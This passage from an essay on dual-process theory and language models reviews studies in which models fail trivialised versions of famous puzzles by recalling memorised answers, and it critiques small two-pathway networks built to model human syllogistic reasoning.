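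*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) alters 97 famous logic and maths puzzles to make them trivial. In one of the original puzzles, two chameleons of different colours both turn the third colour when they meet, and the solver must work out whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all become the same colour. The answer is no, and the proof takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so the answer is obviously yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

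All ten models did worse on the trivial versions, with GPT-4o falling from 75.3% to 19.6% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also put the trivial version in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. Some of the results were:

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
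| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model improved when the wording no longer resembled the famous puzzle, so familiarity was part of the problem. In the new setting, GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, but o1 regained only 9 of 27. This suggests that o1 had other difficulties with easy questions, or that it still associated the new setting with the original. On 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to the one for the original.

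*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of error in eleven models on 149 variations of 25 logic puzzles. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variations.

Reasoning does not reliably prevent these errors and can cause them. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tested models on a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that their number would not change. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and gave the Fibonacci sequence.

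Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also did worse than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash on the trivial puzzles. But the gap was even larger in the new settings, so it may reflect a general weakness on easy questions more than a failure to override memorised answers.

### Is a memorised answer an intuition?

A defender of dual-process theory can accept all of this and still call the memorised answer the model's own Type 1 response. The argument is reasonable, since Type 1 processes include overpractised skills such as reading the colour word in the Stroop task. A riddle that appears many times in the training data could similarly trigger its usual answer, which the model would have to suppress when the riddle changes.

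But this reply makes the theory much less useful for studying models. Psychologists chose their lures by asking what tempts people. On the altered riddles, the answer that tempts people is correct, and the models' wrong answers are ones that many people fail to think of even on the originals. Researchers could therefore no longer use a theory of human intuition to predict which problems will mislead a model. They would have to study its training data, or test what it has memorised, as Fascendini and colleagues did.

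The reply also implies that a second process adds little to the explanation, because a single process that weighs familiar wording against the details of the question makes the same predictions about altered riddles. A defender of two processes would need to show that deliberation corrects memorised answers more than it corrects other errors of similar difficulty. The infertile rabbits are a counterexample, though only one.

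### Models built with two pathways

A different way to ask whether one process is enough is to build models of human reasoning with and without a separate deliberative part. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, did this for the 64 standard pairs of syllogistic premises. For each pair, small networks had to predict how often people choose each of nine answers, one of which is that no valid conclusion follows. Anthony trained them on about four-fifths of the syllogisms at a time and tested them on the rest:

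| Network | Adjustable parameters | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single network | 2,505 | 0.711 |
| Intuition pathway | 165 | 0.727 |
| Deliberation pathway | 470 | 0.815 |

The deliberation pathway predicted people's answers significantly better than the intuition pathway, especially how often they said that nothing follows. It did not significantly outperform the plain network (p = 0.19), so the results don't establish that a separate deliberative pathway is necessary.

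The design makes even the significant difference hard to interpret. Anthony deliberately gave the intuition pathway very little capacity. The two pathways read the same premises and work separately, so the deliberation pathway never receives an intuitive answer to override. Together they amount to a single network with a different structure. The plain network may have done worse because it had over 2,500 parameters and only about 51 syllogisms to learn from, so it could easily memorise them. A plain network of about 470 parameters would be a fairer comparison.

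Both pathways also learned from the same set of human answers. A better test of dual-process theory would train one pathway on people's first answers, given under time pressure and memory load, and the other on their final answers. It would then check whether the two together predict new answers better than a single network that receives the time limit as an extra input.

In the thesis *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, Riedmiller (2025) classifies neural networks as System 1 and symbolic programs as System 2, and uses complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, to argue that intelligent behaviour requires both. Part of the motivation is that language models fail systematically at formal reasoning. That is less true than it was, since four of the models that Poddar and colleagues tested scored at least 99% on syllogisms.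 Even if combining the two systems were the most efficient way to reason, it would not follow that a person or a model gives a wrong answer because one process failed to correct the other.
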